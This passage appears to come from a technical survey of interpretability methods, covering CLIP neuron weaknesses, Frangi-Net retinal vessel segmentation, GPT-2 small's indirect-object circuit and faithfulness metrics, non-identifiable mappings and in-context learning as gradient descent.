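Some people object that these are hardly errors, because a photograph of an apple with a note saying "iPod" contains both an apple and the word, and CLIP has to choose a single label. The objection is fair for classification with captions, since CLIP makes far fewer mistakes if the available captions describe the note as well as the apple. But the rates in the table come from classifiers with fixed weights and no captions. In either case, a user who wants to know what is in the photograph gets a wrong answer.

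Neuron descriptions also suggest possible weaknesses that nobody has tested in this way. OpenAI reports a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Earlier photo-tagging software had publicly confused the two. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not by itself make a network prejudiced. To predict a biased answer, a researcher also needs to show that the answer depends on the neuron.

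A list of neurons can reveal only so much about a network. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat heads and cars, though researchers reinterpreted it in 2026. CLIP can also often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI found neither a neuron for the city nor a combination such as "California" plus "city". Presumably a network can also have weaknesses that don't show up in any one neuron.

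A year before the CLIP study, Mu and Andreas tried a similar approach with pictures instead of words. They used descriptions of neurons to choose image patches, which they pasted into photographs to change a classifier's answer. These tests need a comparison with other patches of the same size, because any foreign object may confuse a classifier. The results are most convincing when researchers can predict the new answer from the description.

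*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a way to automate the slow work of describing thousands of neurons. A second model, trained on several kinds of data such as pictures and text, represents each neuron's meaning as a list of numbers. Researchers can then search a network's neurons like a database or compare them with another network's. But the descriptions can only be as good as the second model. If it confuses objects with their written names, as CLIP did in 2021, it may give a neuron the wrong meaning and hide the weakness researchers are looking for.

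### Replacing learned stages with known operators

Another approach is to replace a learned stage with a known operation and see whether the network still works. Fu, Breininger and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach Towards Understanding Deep Networks* for the task of marking blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The usual tool for this task is a U-Net, a convolutional network that first shrinks the picture to capture the context and then enlarges it again to mark individual pixels. The known operation was the Frangi filter, a 1998 formula for finding tubes.

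The Frangi filter measures how brightness curves around each pixel. Across a dark vessel, brightness falls and then rises again, so it curves strongly upwards. Along the vessel it hardly changes. The filter blurs the picture slightly and computes the second derivatives of brightness, which give two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂. They are the curvatures in two perpendicular directions, and λ₂ is the one with the larger absolute value. The score is 0 if λ₂ is negative, because the pixel then lies on something bright. Otherwise it is

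V = exp(−R²/(2β²)) × (1 − exp(−S²/(2c²))),

where R = |λ₁|/|λ₂| and S = √(λ₁² + λ₂²).

The first factor is close to 1 for a line, where λ₁ is almost zero, and small for a round spot, where the two curvatures are similar. The second factor is close to 0 where brightness hardly curves at all, which suppresses faint noise. The constants β and c set how strict the two tests are. With β = 0.5 and c = 1, the starting values that Fu and colleagues used, the scores are:

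| Pixel | λ₁ | λ₂ | First factor | Second factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a clear dark vessel | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| On a faint dark vessel | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| On a round dark spot | 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| On a bright line | 0 | −2 | – | – | 0 |

The formula barely responds to faint vessels, and it gives a low score where two vessels cross, because brightness at a crossing curves in both directions, as it does at a round spot. The filter repeats the calculation with different amounts of blur to detect vessels of different widths.

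Fu and colleagues used Frangi-Net, a network whose layers carry out the steps of the formula at eight levels of blur. Its weights start at the values in the formula, and training can adjust them. The researchers compared several arrangements on DRIVE, a set of 40 retinal photographs, half of them for testing. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen vessel pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel. The AUC is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

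| Arrangement | Trainable weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Frangi-Net alone | 6,525 | 0.961 |
| U-Net alone | 111,536 | 0.974 |
| U-Net followed by Frangi-Net | about 118,000 | 0.975 |
| Guided filter followed by Frangi-Net | 9,575 | 0.972 |

On its own, Frangi-Net did worse than the U-Net, but it did as well when a U-Net prepared the picture first. Fu and colleagues concluded that the weak point was the preparation of the picture, not the formula for finding vessels. Consistent with this, the U-Net reduced noise and strengthened the contrast of small vessels. In the example above, a tenfold increase in contrast would make the faint vessel as clear as the other one and raise its score from 0.02 to 0.86.

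The combination with a U-Net is weak evidence by itself, because a U-Net can find vessels without help and might have marked them in the picture, leaving Frangi-Net with little to do. Two experiments make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In one, training penalised the U-Net for changing the picture too much, and the result was only slightly worse. In the other, the researchers replaced the U-Net with a much smaller stage of 3,050 weights, based on the guided filter.

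A guided filter computes each pixel of its output as a weighted sum of the pixels in the input picture,

qᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(I) pⱼ,

where p is the input and the weights W depend on a second picture, I, called the guide. People normally use it to smooth away noise without blurring edges. In this case, a small network produced the guide, and training determined what that network did.

After training, the guided-filter stage strengthened small vessels and removed broad differences in brightness, such as the bright disc where the optic nerve enters the eye. A guided filter usually smooths a picture while preserving its edges, but Fu and colleagues explain that the formula allows this result because a different guide can produce a different kind of filter. Anyone who relied on the usual properties would have made wrong predictions about the stage, so engineers who build an operation into a network still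 have to check what it does after training.

The results show that the task can be divided into improving the picture and then applying something like the Frangi filter, but not that an ordinary U-Net works this way. To establish a mapping, researchers would have to find stages in the U-Net whose activations match the improved picture or the two curvatures, and test them with interchange interventions. Swapping a single stage would be better evidence if the rest of the network stayed fixed, as Palumbo and colleagues require for replaceability. Fu and colleagues trained each arrangement as a whole, so the other stages could adapt to the new one. Two methods with nearly equal AUCs may also miss different vessels, so the small network and the U-Net may have different weaknesses.

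### Do known operators limit the error?

The field of known operator learning builds known operations into networks. It appeals to people who study failures because part of the mapping is there from the start. In *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*, Maier, Köstler and colleagues (2021) discuss Sutton's objection that general methods overtake such hybrids once enough computing power is available. They accept that this makes sense if performance is all that matters, but reply that medical imaging also needs insight into how a result comes about.

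They also cite a mathematical argument, that every known operation in a network lowers the limit on its largest possible error. Two stages are enough to see why. Suppose the correct calculation is g(u(x)), and a network learns approximate versions of both steps. The learned u is wrong by at most a, and the learned g is wrong by at most b. Suppose also that g enlarges an error in its input by a factor of at most L. Then

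largest possible error ≤ L × a + b.

If a = 0.01, b = 0.02 and L = 3, the limit is 0.05. Using the exact g removes b and lowers the limit to 0.03, while using the exact u instead removes a and lowers it to 0.02. The known operation also has no weights to learn, so the network may need fewer training examples. Maier and colleagues report that experiments support this.

The argument assumes that the known operation is a step in the correct calculation, but nobody knows whether this is true for retinal vessels. The Frangi filter gives low scores at crossings, so using it exactly would preserve that error. Training can also change Frangi-Net's weights, so its layers may no longer compute the original formula. Even a tighter limit on the worst-case error doesn't guarantee better results in practice. Frangi-Net alone consists almost entirely of known operations, yet it did worse than the U-Net,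 which has none designed for finding vessels.

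## Do circuits account for a model's errors as well as its successes?

Researchers usually ablate everything outside a circuit and judge it by its average performance on a task. As with the logic formulas, this average can be excellent even if the circuit reproduces none of the model's mistakes.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the recipient, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the giver. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how this works in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the recipient a higher logit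 than the giver 99.3 per cent of the time.

Three steps are enough to solve the task: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 heads in seven groups carry out these steps:

| Group | Heads | Where they write | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
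| Previous token heads | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this word |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to that copy and also pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last word | Read the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last word | Attend to names and lower their logits |
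| Backup name movers | 8 | Last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

A head's attention depends on a query, computed at the position where the head writes, and on keys, computed at the positions it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they match the giver's keys less well, which leaves more attention for the recipient. ("S" stands for the subject, the giver.)

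To find these connections, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the route from one component to another. They did not analyse the MLP layers, so the circuit covers only the attention heads, although the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

The three-step algorithm has an obvious weakness, because it leaves no name to output when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the recipient's name in an extra sentence. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then hands over a bottle of milk. The model wrongly preferred the giver in 23.4 per cent of these cases, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary sentences. It did so in only 0.4 per cent of cases when the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, so the added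 length was not the cause. The mapping had predicted a new weakness, though the researchers concede that people could have found these sentences without it. The algorithm doesn't explain why the model was still right in more than three quarters of cases.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contain three different names. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, but not which name occurs twice. The recipient's logit exceeded the giver's by an average of 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87 per cent.

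This score depends as much on the test as on the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the measurement with small changes to the procedure, and the scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole heads, gave much higher scores. Resample ablation, which replaces activations with those from a single other sentence, gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word also gave lower scores than leaving each head intact at the words where the circuit needs it. The seven earlier studies it compared had used seven different procedures.

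Often no single procedure is correct, because the ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. If activations are replaced with averages instead, the rest of the network still provides this information, and the circuit only has to choose between the names.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit gap by the model's. Suppose the model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100 per cent. Scoring each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between sentences and concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for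 many single sentences. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's gap is close to zero.

A circuit can also perform better than the model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to sentences that repeat the recipient's name:

| Recipient's name appears | Model's logit gap | Circuit's logit gap | Faithfulness |
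|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The repeated name makes the model much less certain but has little effect on the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second mentions of both names. In the circuit, the ablation removes the signal that causes the uncertainty by cutting the recipient's route to the heads that detect duplicates, so those heads detect only the giver as a duplicate.

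Average scores can also hide large differences on individual inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. They compared each circuit's next-word probabilities with the model's by KL divergence, which is zero if the two are identical. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. For the indirect-object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the highest was 14.64. In that worst case, the model completed "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit produced "them".

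Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst sentences often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The ten worst cases are weak evidence for this. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six are the same sentence, and the other four of the ten all involve a basketball. The object still seems to matter, even though the three-step algorithm uses only the names.

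A circuit for completing "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year matched the model much more closely. Its top answer was the same as the model's even in the ten worst cases.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

None of these scores treats the model's errors separately. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, divide the prompts by whether the model answers them correctly and calculate two figures:

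correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

They tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues and three that automated methods had found. ACDC removes connections one at a time if this changes the output very little, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate which connections matter, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. With averages as replacements, the results for indirect objects were:

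| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. For the circuit found by hand, the overall agreement is therefore

0.00884 × 15.2% + 0.99116 × 99.5% ≈ 98.8%.

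The circuit agrees with the model on nearly 99 per cent of prompts but reproduces few of its errors. A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time and reproduce none of them. The circuit misses about 750 of the model's 884 errors and about 500 of its 99,116 right answers, so errors account for some 60 per cent of the disagreements, though they make up less than 1 per cent of the prompts. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gives the right answer whenever it misses an error, and picking a name at random would reproduce about half of the errors.

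All three automated methods aimed to match the model's output probabilities, whether or not its answer was right. But the model got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits wrong, so errors could have had little influence. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving errors half the total weight in ACDC. The circuit then reproduced 37.0 per cent of the model's errors, up from 9.3 per cent, but its agreement with the model's right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. On 100,000 prompts, that would mean reproducing about 245 more errors and over 7,000 fewer right answers.

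Rarity also can't explain the results on science questions from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because the language model Gemma-2 wrongly answered 38.4 per cent of the harder questions used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers but only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

A better search may not help if the score prefers the wrong circuit. The same research group tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using pairs of equally large circuits for four language-model tasks. The circuits came from ACDC, EAP-IG, Edge-SP and EAP, the method on which EAP-IG builds. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, a common faithfulness score favoured the circuit that behaved less like the model on new prompts. (For the task with years, the comparison was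 of valid answers, not agreement with the model.)

Geng and colleagues suspect that some circuits are less disrupted than others by the replacement activations. A test on 100 chosen cases supports this, since restoring selected original activations reversed the wrong preference in 96 of them. But their measure of behaviour counts right and wrong answers together, so on a task where errors are rare, a circuit could score well and still fail to account for most of the errors.

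### Close calls and counterexamples

The gap could exist simply because models often err when two answers are nearly tied, and any disturbance, including an ablation, can then change the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing wrong answers with right ones that had almost the same margin, the difference between the model's two highest logits.

For indirect objects, close calls explain little of the circuit's failure to reproduce errors. Of the 884 errors, 805 were matched with similarly close right answers. On these matched prompts, the circuit found by hand reproduced 94.9 per cent of the model's right answers and 14.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Random disturbances would flip close calls in both directions, but when this circuit changes the model's answer, it nearly always favours the right name. This suggests that the circuit lacks something that pulls the model towards the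 wrong name.

On some of the science questions, however, narrow margins explain the whole gap between right answers and errors. With 2 per cent of the connections, a circuit for Llama-3.1 preserved 80.0 per cent of right answers on the harder questions and 54.9 per cent of errors. Among right answers with margins matching those of the errors, it preserved only 46.7 per cent. For Gemma-2 on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after matching at several circuit sizes. The subtraction figures are less informative because only 20 of the 56 errors had a match.

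The clearest counterexample comes from a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. Given a function's list of arguments and a description of the first few, it has to name the next one. Zhang and colleagues let it choose among 14 candidates, and it was wrong on 35 per cent of the test prompts:

| Circuit | Replacement activations | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
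|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads found by hand | Averages | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| 8 heads found by hand | From another prompt | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| 500 connections found by EAP-IG | Averages | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 500 connections found by EAP-IG | From another prompt | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| 500 connections found by EAP-IG | Learned constants | 89.9% | 60.0% |

The EAP-IG circuit reproduces at least 60 per cent of the model's errors with every kind of replacement, while guessing among 14 candidates would reproduce only about 7 per cent. Circuits can therefore capture a large share of a model's mistakes. But when this circuit reproduces errors and right answers at the same rate, it loses about a third of the right answers. When the replacements are constants trained to make the circuit's output resemble the model's, it reproduces 90 per cent of the right answers, 30 points more than its rate for errors.

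A small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a circuit is good. For the eight heads found by hand, switching from averages to another prompt narrows the gap from 41 points to 8, almost entirely because the circuit gets worse at reproducing right answers.

### Adding the missing errors back

To find out what the indirect-object circuit lacks, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add. They considered 3,574 additions, each restoring one head's output at one position, such as the recipient's name or the last word. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested them exactly, alone and in groups. The search score rewarded error agreement and penalised larger circuits and any loss of more than half a percentage point in correct agreement. After a final round of deletions, 63 additions remained.

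On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the additions had these effects:

| | Original circuit | With 63 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reproduced | 32 of 225 (14.2%) | 169 of 225 (75.1%) |
| Right answers reproduced | 99.34% | 98.93% |
| Overall agreement | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement barely changes. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would hardly notice the improvement on errors.

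Adding heads at random might also raise error agreement, because a larger circuit contains more of the model. Random additions of the same kind raised it to between 17 and 41 per cent, so size accounts for some of the improvement but not most of it. Raising the giver's logit by a constant on every prompt also reproduces some errors, but for the same loss of right answers it reached only 20.4 per cent agreement.

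The result also holds with another ablation. When the researchers used activations from other prompts instead of averages, the additions raised error agreement from 40.9 to 60.9 per cent and correct agreement from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent. But on a further 5,200 prompts, the additions lowered correct agreement by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow. The extended circuit is more than three times the size of the original and still does not reproduce 56 of the 225 errors.

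### Where the wrong name comes from

Zhang and colleagues then studied the 137 newly reproduced errors and found two computations that the original circuit leaves out. The first involves the object. One of their examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the answer should be "Sara" but the model prefers "Courtney":

1. The added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, to later parts of the network.
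2. This changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second mention of Courtney.
3. The name movers' queries change as a result, and they attend more to Courtney.
4. The name movers copy the name they attend to, so the wrong name wins.

To test the later steps, the researchers patched the altered S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. This was enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. So the name movers work as described, but they receive a signal that the original circuit doesn't contain.

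To test the role of the object, the researchers replaced the information the added heads take from it with what they would take from "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads, but not all of it.

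The second computation affects how the network retrieves the right name. Five heads in the first layer change how the network represents the recipient, which alters the keys that later heads use to find the recipient's name. The name movers then attend to that name less, and the negative name movers, which lower its logit, attend to it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit made it produce the wrong name on 35 of the 137 prompts. Patching the keys at the giver's name, or at the remaining positions, produced none of the errors.

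Wang and colleagues had left these keys out and examined the queries instead. They explained that they assumed the keys of the recipient's name would contain little information specific to the task, because the name comes early in the sentence. This choice was reasonable for explaining how the model usually succeeds, but it left one source of the model's errors out of the circuit.

The two computations overlap. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than 137, for at least 18 of the errors either change is enough on its own.

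Another study found an even stronger effect of the object, though with a different test. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 similar sentences with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. They let the model continue freely and counted every answer that did not start with the recipient's name as a failure, so some failures may be sensible continuations rather than a choice of the wrong person.

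They also found a sparse-autoencoder feature, apparently for cryptographic keys, that was on average 56 times as active in failures as in successes. Removing this feature, which had seemed to explain why keys cause trouble, left the model with two right answers out of 45 instead of three. When they repeated the analysis with four other random samples, a different feature ranked first each time. The feature accompanies the failures but isn't enough to cause them. The patching experiments of Zhang and colleagues are better evidence about causes because patching changed the answer.

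### Using a circuit to diagnose an error

When the model wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara" on a sentence and the circuit ranks "Sara" higher, the circuit has left out the cause of the error. The circuit's heads have the same weights in both runs, which differ only in what the researchers ablated, so something in the ablated part must have changed the answer. The circuit found by hand fails to reproduce about 85 per cent of the model's errors in this way. Studying it more closely can show how the model usually finds the right name, but not why it failed on these sentences. An engineer who changed the circuit's heads to fix such an error might compensate for the cause without finding it.

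It makes sense to run a circuit on the failing prompt before using it to explain the failure. If the circuit gives the right answer, the next step is to restore ablated components until the error returns, as Zhang and colleagues did. A circuit that reproduces an error may still not explain it, since raising the giver's logit by a constant also reproduces some errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test.

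Their extended circuit passes much of this test but is not yet a mapping onto known operations. They showed that information about the object can weaken the suppression of the giver's name, but not which property of the object does this. The result therefore can't be used to predict which objects will cause errors, as the three-step algorithm could be used to predict errors with repeated names. The case study also covers only one circuit in one small model, and errors in other models may have quite different causes.

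## Can one network have several correct mappings?

The four circuits for picking a name in GPT-2 small were about equally good at reproducing the model's right answers, but they differed in how well they reproduced its errors. Complete mappings can also give the same explanation of a network's successes but different explanations of its failures, even if they pass every interchange intervention.

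Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. One layer passes the digits on unchanged and the next adds all three at once, so the network never computes a partial sum. A researcher who suspects that it first computes a + b can still look for this value along a direction, as distributed alignment search does. The value is 3 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 9 for the source input (4, 5, 7). Replacing the 3 with 9 while keeping a − b and c fixed changes the base digits to 4, 5 and 3. The network then outputs 12, as it would if it computed a + b first. A researcher who suspects b + c can use a different direction. Replacing 5 with 12 while keeping b − c and a fixed changes the base digits to 1, 5.5 and 6.5, and the output is 13, again as predicted. Both mappings pass the test on every pair of inputs.

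The two mappings predict different failures. Suppose the network's layers can't store a partial sum above 15. If the network computes a + b first, it should get 9 + 8 + 0 wrong and 0 + 8 + 9 right. If it computes b + c first, it should get 9 + 8 + 0 right and 0 + 8 + 9 wrong. The real network stores neither partial sum and gets both problems right.

### Counting mappings in tiny networks

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests likewise determine a mapping uniquely. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can produce XOR in many ways, for example as "A or B, but not both".

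The researchers first worked from the network to the algorithm. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They also worked from the algorithm to the network, searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 alignments that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

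When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once left fewer possible mappings, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

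These counts overstate the problem for diagnosis, because some of the mappings hardly differ. The paper lists all 24 sets of labels for one XOR circuit, and two of them differ only in the label of the output neuron. Let p and q be the two neurons that feed the output. According to one set of labels, the output is 1 if p is off. According to the other, it is 1 if p is off and q is on:

| Inputs | p | q | Output if the rule is "p is off" | Output if the rule is "p is off and q is on" |
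|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input does this | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules agree on every input because no input switches off both neurons. Their predictions differ only if something disturbs the network. If q failed on the inputs 0 and 1, the answer would still be right under the first rule but wrong under the second. An interchange intervention could tell the two rules apart by combining p from the inputs 0 and 1 with q from the inputs 1 and 1. The labels only had to fit undisturbed runs, so they were never tested this way.

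Other labels in the list differ because the researchers had to treat each neuron as either on or off. Depending on the cut-off, the same neuron can be labelled "at most one input is 1" or "neither input is 1". Its activation apparently has three levels, one for each possible number of 1s, so each label omits part of that information.

The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, since they did pass interchange interventions. But two binary inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, compared with a million for three digits, so the test was much easier to pass. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why the problem would disappear. In their experiments, preferring the simplest mapping did not single out one explanation.

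### When the alignment does the computing

Distributed alignment search uses straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the alignment can instead be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The researcher uses this function to convert the activations into new variables, exchanges one of them, and converts the result back into activations.

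They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes every interchange intervention on any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
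5. The network solves the task.

The adding network shows how this is possible. An algorithm could needlessly split the first digit into a remainder (1 if the digit is odd, 0 if it is even) and an even number, then add everything up. On the base (1, 2, 3), the remainder is 1 and the even number is 0. The source (4, 5, 7) has a remainder of 0, so after the exchange the algorithm outputs 0 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. A non-linear alignment can split the digit in the same way, exchange the remainder and put the digit back together. The 1 becomes a 0, and the network also outputs 5, even though only the alignment checks whether the digit is odd.

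The general proof works similarly. Every input produces different activations, so the alignment can identify the input from them and compute any variable in the algorithm. After an exchange, it has to return activations that produce the algorithm's new answer, and the third assumption ensures that they exist. When the exchange changes nothing, the network's own answer has to be right, so the proof needs the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as extreme overfitting. They proved that the alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

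To see what can be learned in practice, the researchers trained alignments and tested them on new pairs. One small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear alignments, the algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network makes them. With non-linear alignments, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons happen.

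Another algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of alignment. The non-linear alignment could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy did not exceed 55 per cent on the usual 1.28 million. So even a flexible alignment can't fit every algorithm in practice.

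The results for untrained networks are more worrying. When the small network had its random starting weights, the most flexible alignment reached over 80 per cent for the algorithm with both comparisons. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of picking the right name. The algorithm for this task had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear alignments fitted it perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also fitted it, less well, to the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task.

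These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are strong evidence against trusting a flexible alignment, because an untrained network has learned no method for a mapping to describe.

### Readable features in random networks

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds have a similar problem. Researchers often have a language model describe what activates a feature, then score the description by how well it helps a model predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores between Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with random weights.

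The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the small models than in the large ones. But the test can detect meaningless features. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to the level of guessing.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. A feature that is active only for the word "river" is easy to describe, but it requires no learned computation. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

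A high score shows only that the description fits the feature, not that the network computes with it. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, and Heap and colleagues believe that some clearly result from learned computation.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For instance, a model that reads a few English words with their French translations will often translate the next word. Researchers have matched in-context learning to several known learning methods. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on a simpler task, in which the prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the network predicts the output for a new input, x*.

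Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. This method improves a rule by repeatedly changing it in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Suppose the rule is y = w·x, with w = 0 at the start:

1. The error on the examples is (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².
2. One step of size η changes w from 0 to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ.
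3. The prediction for the new input is therefore (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x*).
4. A linear attention layer, which doesn't force its attention weights to add up to one, computes Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), where q is the query, kᵢ are the keys and vᵢ are the values it copies.
5. If q = x*, kᵢ = xᵢ and vᵢ = (η/N)yᵢ, the two formulas are identical.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on regression problems, the results closely matched this construction. For one linear layer, the mapping is about as precise as a mapping can be. The dispute is about deeper networks and models trained on ordinary text.

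Other methods can solve the same task. Least squares finds the w with the smallest total error. Ridge regression also penalises large values of w, which pulls its answer towards zero. Bayesian averaging considers a range of possible rules and gives more weight to those that are common and fit the examples well. The following examples all lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer for x* = 3 is always 6:

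| Method | Examples at x = 1 and 2 | Examples at x = 1 and 1 | Examples at x = 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 0.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 30.0 |
| Least squares | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ridge regression, penalty w² | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Bayesian average over w = 1 and w = 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

(The last row assumes that both values of w are equally common and that the outputs contain noise with a variance of 1.)

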